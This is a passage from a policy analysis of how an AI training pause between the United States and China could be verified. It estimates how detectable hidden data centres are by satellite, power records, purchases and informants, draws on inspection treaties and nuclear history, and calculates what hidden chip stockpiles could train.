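Reinforcement learning also weakens the case for relying on inference checks. A rule that permits inference but forbids training assumes that the two remain distinct, yet developers already do much of their post-training by running models and scoring the results. If that share grows, inspectors will also have to find out where the models' outputs go. A sensible plan would spend most of the early money on inference checks but start work on training checks at the same time, since these are harder, will take longer to develop, and would be needed for a lasting agreement.

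## Finding data centres that were not declared

All the checks described so far depend on knowing a site's address. Finding undeclared chips means searching the United States and China, which each cover more than nine million square kilometres, for buildings that might look like ordinary warehouses. But a large computing site still needs construction, electricity, cooling, equipment and staff, and outsiders can sometimes notice these.

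### What a hidden site gives away

Arms control treaties have long relied on national technical means, such as satellites and intercepted signals. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or to impede them by deliberate concealment. A pause agreement could include both promises. Hiding a site would then violate the agreement, even if nobody could prove what was inside.

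| Sign | Who might notice it | Useful from about | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellites, local officials | 10 megawatts | Warehouses, light factories, ordinary data centres |
| Grid connection | Power companies, satellites | 10 megawatts | Bitcoin mines, chemical plants, large hospitals |
| Heat | Thermal satellites | 10 megawatts | Foundries, food factories, heated greenhouses |
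| Cooling equipment | Satellites, aircraft | 5 to 10 megawatts | Large offices, hospitals, hotels |
| Purchases | Suppliers, customs, banks | 1,000 chips | Universities, cloud companies, resellers |
| Fibre links | Telecoms companies | No dependable size | Offices, ordinary data centres |
| Staff movements | Intelligence agencies, recruiters | Several hundred staff | Military laboratories, secretive companies |
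| Informants | Intelligence agencies, a treaty body | Any size | Rumours, grudges, planted stories |
| Intercepted communications | Intelligence agencies | Any size | Other secret government work |

The sizes for cooling and electricity are based on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how well proposed AI agreements could be enforced. The other sizes are rough judgements.

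The best time to look for an undeclared data centre is during construction, because the transformers and cooling equipment are still in the open. Commercial satellites have photographed nearly all the world's land daily since late 2017, so analysts who become suspicious of a building can check earlier images of its construction. At three metres per pixel, a building of 2,000 square metres covers about 220 pixels in these images, which is enough to show its shape but not what is inside.

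Satellite heat measurements are more useful for checking a suspect building than for finding one. Ten megawatts spread over a square 100 metres across is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as strong midday sunshine. But cooling towers release most of their heat in water vapour, so the surfaces a satellite sees may be only slightly warm. A warm roof would be more informative if the owner had declared the building an empty warehouse.

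Inspectors can identify a buyer from purchase records before they know where the chips are. In *Covert Compute*, a report from the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. The evidence includes purchases by universities and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips. Inspectors could use such records to decide whose buildings to examine first, but a university that buys a server may just be doing research.

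Monitoring fibre links is of limited use. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the distinctive traffic of a training run, in which chips exchange updates, stays on the site's internal network. Traffic on the outside cable is modest and intermittent. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect pumps and fans, even underground, but someone has to place them near a site that is already under suspicion.

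### Staff, informants and whistleblowers

An undeclared project can also be noticed when the people working on it drop out of public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. This method would be harder to use now, because AI companies already keep much of their research private. A group of well-known researchers leaving for an unknown employer would still be worth investigating.

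Informants are among the few sources that could identify a small site. Suppose each person who knows the secret has the same independent chance *p* of revealing it in a year. With *n* people, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 0.5%, the chance is 22% for a project with 50 people and 92% for one with 500. Over six months, it falls to about 12% and 71%. Real projects probably keep secrets better than this, since they choose loyal staff and tell most of them very little. The calculation still shows why a small site with few staff is hard to find through informants as well as by satellite.

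The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection among its verification methods, so that employees can credibly confirm what their employers claim. To reveal a hidden site, employees would have to contradict their own government. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician, gave a British newspaper photographs of the secret nuclear plant at Dimona. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could require both countries to legalise reporting to a joint body and to let an informant's family leave the country. Beijing would have to amend its secrecy laws, and employees might reasonably doubt these protections.

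AI could make the intelligence work easier in some ways and harder in others. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also greatly increase disinformation, so human sources will matter more. It also suggests that counter-intelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate.

### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

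Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems:

1. preventing escape from the control regime, so that monitored chips can't break the rules;
2. preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, so that every new chip goes to a monitored site;
3. detecting hidden capacity, so that existing chips outside the system come to light.

They then sort the measures in eight published proposals under these headings. Five are familiar: the MIRI draft agreement and the papers by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. The other three are by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, and Akash Wasil and colleagues. All eight include measures for the first two problems. Six would use satellites to find hidden sites, five would monitor power consumption, and five would protect whistleblowers. The proposals by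 Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include none of the detection measures in the comparison.

As the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, hidden data centres get harder to find, because smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings and there are more ordinary buildings to rule out. Monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones both stay manageable, because inspectors can always switch off a monitored chip and a handful of companies control the supply of new chips. If the tracking works, inspectors mostly need to search for hidden sites at the start, since no more chips can reach them after that.

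For a site that nobody is trying to hide, the results are roughly as follows:

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Mostly reliable | Unreliable | Nothing distinctive to see | No permission |
| Aircraft and drones | Mostly reliable, with more detail | Unreliable | Nothing distinctive to see | Access to airspace |
| Electricity records | Load visible, purpose unclear | Blends in with mid-size businesses | Blends in with millions of customers | The power company's help |
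| Documents and human sources | Useful but incomplete | Fewer traces | Fewer still | Varies |

Smaller data centres are harder to find mainly because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

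The country has nearly six million commercial buildings, most of them small, so the 3% of small ones with a cooling tower number well over 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the tall arrays at a data centre look different from the compact units on most of these roofs, which should help distinguish them.

The figure of 10,000 comes mainly from AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer's test of a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the method's real limit could be as low as a third of the published one. Clymer's sample consisted of sites that were already known, and the success of a search for undeclared ones would also depend on how many ordinary buildings the program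 flagged by mistake.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on a single public analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) summarise the work in *Is a pause enforceable?* and conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though concealment may raise that figure.

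### The power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents

Satellites detect data centres by their cooling equipment, which depends on how much power they use, so the detection limit is a power level of about 10 megawatts. The amount of computing this power supports depends on the chip. The figures in the table include power for servers and networking, plus 12% for cooling.

| Chip | Chips needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents | Power draw | H100-equivalents at 10 megawatts |
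|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 32,000 | 29 megawatts | 3,500 |
| Huawei 910C | 13,000 | 21 megawatts | 4,700 |
| Nvidia H100 | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 7,100 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 4,000 | 7.5 megawatts | 13,400 |

A hidden site full of Huawei chips would therefore be considerably easier to find than one with the same computing power in Blackwells. The detection limit also gets worse over time as chips become more efficient. If the next generation of chips halved the power needed for each operation, a site with nearly 27,000 H100-equivalents would draw only 10 megawatts. Negotiators should state the limit in megawatts and recalculate the equivalent computing power whenever a new chip appears.

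Fourteen megawatts is a lot of power for a building of 2,000 square metres, but it is a small load for an industrial country. A car factory that makes 250,000 vehicles a year, using about 700 kilowatt-hours for each, averages 20 megawatts. A large aluminium smelter can use more than 700 megawatts. China consumed over ten trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of more than 1,100 gigawatts, so the site would account for about one part in 80,000 of the country's consumption.

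Other computing sites most closely resemble undeclared AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably misses many in China. They also cite 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. Mines run day and night, as AI training sites do, so power records alone don't distinguish the two. An inspector on site could tell them apart in minutes, because mining machines look nothing like AI servers.

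### What concealment does to the estimate

Koopmanschap and Barten don't rely on the 10,000 figure if the host is trying to hide the site. They say hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A government could, for example, generate its own electricity so that the power company's records would show nothing unusual. Both authors say concealment is under-studied and very uncertain.

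Koopmanschap and Barten also try to use ownership records to set an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million too, leaving around a million unaccounted for, and they treat that number as the rough limit.

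This limit is too high to be very useful. A million H100s in one place would draw 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, and would be almost impossible to miss. The same million spread over 100 sites would be much harder to find. A company whose chip stock is known could also help its government hide some of the chips.

Public catalogues of data centres are of limited help in China. Epoch AI estimated that its list of GPU clusters covered 10 to 20% of the world's total by computing power in early 2025, but only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. American analysts would therefore have to rely more on secret intelligence. Chinese analysts would find many more documents, because American developers need permits and local newspapers report on their plans. However, Chinese analysts would also have far more ordinary data centres to check.

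### From thousands of suspects to a few

No single sign is enough to identify a hidden data centre, because even a good test produces too many false alarms when almost all the buildings it checks are ordinary. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings of a plausible size and five of them are hidden AI sites. A satellite program that finds 90% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would flag about 1,000 ordinary buildings and four or five hidden sites.

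Each additional, independent sign shortens the list:

| Evidence | Hidden sites that pass | Innocent buildings that pass | Innocent buildings left | Hidden sites left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 90% | 1% | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| Unexplained power use | 90% | 5% | 50 | 4.1 |
| Suspicious purchases | 50% | 10% | 5 | 2.0 |

All the percentages are invented, but they show the trade-off. After the second test, six random visits would have roughly a 40% chance of including a hidden site. After the third, six visits would cover nearly the whole list, but that test would have removed half of the hidden sites still on it. A single good informant could replace all three tests.

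This also works only if the signs are independent. Koopmanschap and Barten favour combining satellite images with power records because a site that looks ordinary may still use an unusually large amount of electricity. But a single decision, such as installing generators, could keep that electricity use out of the power records and also make the building look industrial, which would explain its cooling plant. The chance of detection would then be lower than the table shows.

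### The secret project in AI 2040

A supplement on covert AI projects to AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China agreement tries to estimate how many chips China could divert before the agreement and what a secret project could do with them. A commenter in *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the supplement's estimate that China could secretly acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that both countries do their jobs well and that China starts a year before the deal.

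The same commenter reports a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The number is so large because the agreement in the scenario starts in 2029, when the world has around 200 million. According to a reply, the figure does not account for the project being discovered later. The range would be 45,000 to 630,000 if applied to the 45 million extrapolated for the end of 2026.

The upper end may be too low for an agreement made soon. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, over 3% of the world total at the time. Their current owners might declare many of these chips, and American intelligence may know where others are. But the supplement assumes competent enforcement before the deal, and recent enforcement has been patchy.

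In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has around 500,000 H100-equivalents and progresses slowly because the legal projects have so many more. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes a reply on behalf of the team that estimates a covert project has about a 10% chance of building AI that surpasses top human experts before 2040 without being caught. Such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. The reply also estimates a roughly 50% chance that the agreement collapses or badly weakens by then.

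That 10% is the chance that the project both stays hidden and succeeds, so the chance that it stays hidden must be at least as high and could be much higher. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

How many hidden chips would matter depends on how much AI development the agreement allows. In the discussion of the plan published by AI Futures Project, one participant argued that a hidden project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage while legal development continued, but might gain one if everyone else had shut down. A critic replied that espionage would have a more than 70% chance of exposing such a project, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years without replacements.

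Neither argument is very reassuring for a short pause, since chips that last five years will easily last six months. The critic did not say what period the 70% covered. If it was ten years, with the same risk of exposure every year, the chance of discovery in the first six months would be only about 6%.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that each country would still have to trust the other's baseline declaration, the inspectors and the rules for weighing evidence, even though the plan's supporters call its verification "trustless". Friedman also notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The plan aims to have about 99% of the world's AI computing declared, but no one could confirm that share without a reliable figure for the total. Even so,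 a partial search could deter a government that feared exposure.

### How suspicion leads to a visit

A government that suspects a building is an undeclared data centre eventually needs someone to go inside. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would allow this through challenge inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-known rules for such inspections, and the Additional Protocol, which many countries have signed with the IAEA, gives nuclear inspectors a weaker version.

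| | Chemical Weapons Convention: challenge inspection | IAEA Additional Protocol: complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The accuser states its concern and the information behind it | For a suspected inconsistency, the agency usually asks for an explanation first |
| Notice | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | Usually 24 hours, or two for another building at a site under inspection |
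| Area | Any place in the country, within a perimeter that the accuser proposes | Nuclear sites and related places; elsewhere, mainly to take environmental samples |
| Refusal | None, but the host may limit what inspectors see | At some locations, a host that can't give access must try to satisfy the agency another way |
| Protection against fishing | Three-quarters of the executive council can stop an abusive request within 12 hours | The agency may not check declarations mechanically or systematically |

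No member has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member that asked for one might have to reveal a source, would risk an accusation in return, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. Members have preferred to ask each other questions in private. It is hard to know whether the threat of an inspection has deterred anyone, because the evidence would look the same either way.

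The convention's timetable would also be too slow for chips. The host may negotiate over the perimeter and has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it inside. Including the minimum notice, that is five days, long enough to remove the servers from a small site. The convention partly addresses this by requiring the host to start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's arrival. A pause treaty should require recording to start when the host receives notice, and entry within a day or so. A transformer yard and cooling plant would be much harder to remove than servers, so inspectors should ask the host to explain an empty hall with a 14-megawatt supply.

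American law could also block inspections. The convention gives the host no right of refusal, but the 1998 law that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If a private owner objects to a challenge inspection, the Senate's conditions also require a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, a higher standard than for a routine visit. A foreign satellite image might not meet that standard. The American version of the Additional Protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance, and China's covers only a narrow range of nuclear activities. If both countries demanded similar exceptions in a pause, they would exempt the places where hidden chips were most likely to be.

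A two-country pause would have no neutral members to vote, so it couldn't copy the executive council, and a quota of inspections would work better. Under the 1986 Stockholm agreement on military activities in Europe, each country had to accept up to three inspections a year but could refuse any beyond that. American inspectors carried out one near Minsk in August 1987. When each side knows that the other will use its whole quota, a request is less of an accusation, and the side making it doesn't need to reveal much evidence.

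The quota could be, for example, six visits in six months, which is enough to check a short list of sites but too few to tour the other country's military bases. The treaty could also limit each visit to one question, such as whether the building holds more than an agreed number of AI chips. The access rules could be the same as on a routine visit, except inspectors would leave once they had the answer. At a small warehouse this might take an hour. At an underground base, the host could show that the power supply was too small for a significant cluster.

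Some countries will refuse inspections anyway. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, after its samples contradicted the country's declaration and American satellite images pointed to the sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency never carried out the inspection, but other governments learned something from the refusal.

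### How long hidden nuclear sites stayed hidden

Nuclear history provides the closest test of national technical means. The dates are approximate, and the last column gives the source or event usually associated with exposure.

| Site | Work began | Exposed | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona reactor, Israel | 1958 | 1960 | 2 | Aerial photographs and diplomatic reports |
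| Electromagnetic enrichment programme, Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | A defector, and inspectors after the Gulf War |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An exiled opposition group |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs taken inside |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
| Kangson suspected enrichment plant, North Korea | 2002 | 2018 | 16 | Satellite images and intelligence reports |

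Most of these times are how long it took the public to find out. Intelligence agencies often knew earlier, sometimes by a year or more. But the list can include only sites that someone found, so it probably makes detection look quicker than it is.

Human sources stand out in this record, even though satellites were available in nearly every case. American analysts had noticed the Syrian building at Al Kibar in satellite images before 2007, but its plain walls and roof hid its purpose until they saw photographs of the interior. An AI data centre could look just as ordinary from above, and chips that had been removed would leave no trace like the one found at Al Kibar. IAEA inspectors visited that site nine months after Israel bombed it and found particles of processed uranium, even though Syria had cleared the ruins.

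Suspicions about undeclared sites have also been wrong. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri. After negotiations, during which Washington promised food aid, an American team visited in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished and mostly empty tunnel complex that was unsuitable for a reactor. The visit took nine months to arrange, longer than a six-month pause.

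Even the fastest exposures in the table took about two years, so finding undeclared sites during a short pause would depend on what each government already knew when it signed. Both governments could start searching now by photographing large building projects, tracing the owners of big power connections and recruiting sources. They would also have an advantage over the agencies that searched for secret reactors, because a site meant for secret use during a pause in the next year or two probably already exists or is under construction, and satellite archives already contain images of its early stages.

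## What a hidden stockpile could train during the pause

Satellites are reliable only above about 10 megawatts, and informants may take years to come forward, so each government would have to accept that the other might have thousands of chips running out of sight. How much that matters depends on what those chips could train before the pause ends. The limit follows from the same formula as for declared chips:

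total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

One H100 running at 40% of its peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can do about 6.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in 180 days (15.6 million seconds).

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
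| 10,000 | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 60,000 | 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 660,000 | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

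The last row is Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which are unlikely to be in one place. The row for 60,000 shows what could be left after a successful search. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project expects its plan could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If China has four million H100-equivalents, the other 1.5% is 60,000. The same share of the American stock would be 480,000, enough for 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in six months, so equally thorough searches in both countries would leave the US with more untraced compute than China.

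The real totals could be lower or higher. If a secret project used several small sites with a mixture of chips, it might achieve only 20% of peak speed, which would halve every figure. If it trained with 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed, as the MIRI draft assumes, the figures would be two and a half times as large, and 10,000 H100s could do about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in six months.

### What frontier models need now

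AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but Anthropic gave a rough figure on 4 December. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less", and adds that the figure includes post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training.

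A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 10,000 H100s about nine and a half months, too long for a six-month pause, but the same chips could finish a run half that size in under five months. A site with 10 megawatts of Blackwells, about 13,400 H100-equivalents, could finish the full run in seven months. So a cluster that satellites might well miss could train a model similar to some recent frontier models within months. backslashN calls this "really bad" for agreements that rely on checking compute.

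Koopmanschap and Barten call the FLOP threshold at which a measure stops being effective its "enforcement breaking point". They estimate that satellites reliably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which puts the breaking point for a satellite search during a six-month pause at about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The largest models probably need much more. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, points out that Anthropic was describing "most" of its models, so the biggest may have used more. Nesov guesses 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> for a larger model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading frontier models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup>.

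| Training run | H100s needed to finish in six months | Time with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1,600 | 1 month |
| 10<sup>26</sup> (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | 16,000 | 9.5 months |
| 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> (Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0) | 48,000 | 2.4 years |
| 10<sup>27</sup> (Sacks's figure for leading models) | 161,000 | 8 years |
| 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> (Nesov's guess for the next model) | 241,000 | 12 years |

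Sacks and Anthropic disagree about regulation. Sacks was objecting to a proposal for safety rules that would start at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a high figure for frontier models makes that threshold look low. Anthropic has supported the lower threshold since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> alone could miss some highly capable models. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since Sacks was describing the leading models and Anthropic was describing most of its own. McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a secret project without Anthropic's methods would need more computing for the same result.

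On these figures, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could train a model similar to many already on the market, but not a next-generation one. This would add little for the United States, whose companies already have such models, but it could help a Chinese developer a lot in trying to catch up.

However, a secret project could start from an existing model and do only the post-training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its better pretraining. The comparison is rough because the companies measured loss on different text and the test settings varied. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also describes a period when training existing models to reason gave gains comparable to those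 from larger models, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

If an important improvement took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of post-training, a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> run, 10,000 H100s could finish the training in a month. A site with 1,600 H100s could finish it within a six-month pause, and satellites would be very unlikely to find a site that small.

### How better methods reduce the number of chips needed

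Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year from now. The MIRI draft uses a slower historical rate of threefold. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years

chips needed = chips needed today ÷ *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

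The table shows how many hidden H100-equivalents a six-month run would need to match today's 10<sup>26</sup> model, depending on when the run starts.

| Start of the run | No progress | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the pause | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| After 6 months | 16,000 | 9,300 | 6,600 |
| After 1 year | 16,000 | 5,400 | 2,700 |
| After 18 months | 16,000 | 3,100 | 1,100 |

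The number falls below 10,000 after just over three months with sixfold progress, or just over five months with threefold progress. A government that wanted two years of protection against a secret copy of a current frontier model would have to find sites as small as about 1,100 H100-equivalents, which draw between one and two megawatts.

In a six-month pause, a secret project would do best to start training at once. Waiting for better methods helps only if more than 1 ÷ ln(*g*) years remain, where *g* is the factor by which methods improve each year. That is about 6.7 months for sixfold yearly progress and 11 months for threefold. A secret project would therefore benefit much less from new methods in a short pause, although it could adopt some of them partway through a run.

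The true rate could be faster than sixfold. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't get much bigger. Radar Digital also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But improvement in the models' measured capabilities has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

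Small projects may also benefit less from new methods than large projects do. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become more useful as runs grow. In an example with invented numbers, one technique improves efficiency by only 10% at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but fourfold at 10<sup>25</sup>. This makes the bottom row of the table doubtful, because 1,100 chips can do only about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in six months. A site with 10,000 chips would lose less, since its runs would be close in size to those of many recent frontier models.

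### Would research slow down during a pause?

A pause could slow research by removing some of its inputs. Dean and Larsen list the inputs to AI development as computing power for training, computing power for experiments, and human and automated labour. Switching off data centres would remove most of the computing power and, because AI agents run on the same chips, much of the automated labour too. Researchers could still come up with ideas, but they would have few chips to test them on.

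Nobody knows how much a shutdown would slow research, but if it cut research to a quarter of its normal pace, progress would fall from sixfold a year to 6<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 1.6-fold. The number of chips needed to match today's 10<sup>26</sup> model would then stay above 10,000 for about a year instead of three months.

Even if all research stopped, developers would still have methods they have found but not yet used in their biggest models. Nesov guesses that such methods, which became available during 2026, have cut the computing needed to about a third. A secret project with access to a leading company's code could use them on the first day.

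The AI Futures Project's plan would let research continue and make all of it public, so a hidden project would get every new method without having to develop it. The commenter backslashN says this was supposed to be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use the methods, but doubts that it still is if frontier training takes so little computing. Another commenter in the same discussion concludes that the pause could not last as long as the plan's designers hoped. For a short pause, this is a reason to stop experiments as well as large runs, at least where inspectors can verify the stop by switching the chips off.

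### What else a secret project needs

The table of training runs overstates what a secret project could train if the project must also do its own research. Developers run many experiments before a final training run, generate data, and abandon some runs that go wrong. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, a company spends 64% of its computing on research and development to make AI more capable. If the company had a million H100-equivalents, that 64% would come to 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in six months, or 40 times the computing used in a final run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

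A million chips is a plausible size for the hypothetical company. The five best-resourced AI developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI. Since 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, those developers probably averaged fewer than two million each. A project with 10,000 chips would need 32 years to do as much computing as the hypothetical company devotes to research in six months.

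But a project that only wanted to copy an existing model could skip most of this research, because the company that built the model had already done it. A government could bring in a few of that company's engineers with their code. If experiments and failed runs used as much computing as the final run, 10,000 H100s could still complete a final run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in six months. If they used four times as much as the final run, it would shrink to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The need for experiments therefore hinders a secret project much more if it is trying to go beyond the frontier than if it is only trying to reach it.

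Better figures for these overheads may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute and says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures.

A secret project also has no customers to provide revenue or usage data. A government could easily cover the cost of a small site. At $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $310 million, and six months of electricity at 14 megawatts would cost about $5 million at eight cents a kilowatt-hour. Recent usage data would be harder to replace, but a project that started with a company's records could probably do without it for some time.

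The lack of new chips would also take a long time to matter. If 5% of its chips failed each year, the project would lose about 2.5% of its computing power in six months and 10% in two years.

Staff are a more serious constraint, because a large team is much more likely than a small one to leak the secret. A small team could use AI agents to do more of the work, but the agents would need some of the hidden chips. If the agents used a fifth of the chips at a 10,000-chip site, the largest training run possible there in six months would fall from 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

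Each month also brings another chance that a satellite, an informant or a careless purchase will reveal the site. Suppose the monthly chance is 10% for a site with 10,000 H100s and 30% for one with 100,000. The smaller site needs nine and a half months for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and has a 37% chance of finishing before it is found. The larger one needs only about a month, which leaves little time to find it, so its chance is about 71% even though it is three times as likely to be found in any given month.

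### What six months without a find would show

A government that searches for six months and finds nothing should worry less, but how much less depends on how good the search was. Suppose the United States initially thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a hidden stock of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose also that, if the stock exists, the search has a 10% chance of finding it each month.

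Imagine 1,000 countries in this position. Of these, 200 have a hidden stock and 800 do not. After six months, the searchers have found about 94 of the hidden stocks and missed the other 106. So among the 906 countries where they have found nothing, 106 still have a hidden stock, which is about 12%. With a prior chance *p*, a monthly detection chance *d*, and *n* months without a find, the remaining chance is

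*p*(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup> ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 − *p*)

The result after six months is very sensitive to both assumptions:

| Prior chance of a hidden stock | 2% detection a month | 10% a month | 30% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 18% | 12% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 47% | 35% | 11% |

Only the left-hand column has any historical support, and that support is thin. The six secret nuclear sites compared earlier stayed hidden for an average of just over six years, equivalent to a detection chance of about 1.3% a month. At that rate, finding nothing for six months would lower the estimated chance of a hidden stockpile only from 20% to 19%. Inspections, factory records and rewards for informants might make detection during a pause several times more likely.

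Two officials could also honestly disagree about the same result. If both trusted the search to find 10% of sites a month, one who began with a 50% suspicion would end at 35%, while one who began at 5% would end below 3%. More months of searching would bring their estimates closer together, but a short pause allows few.

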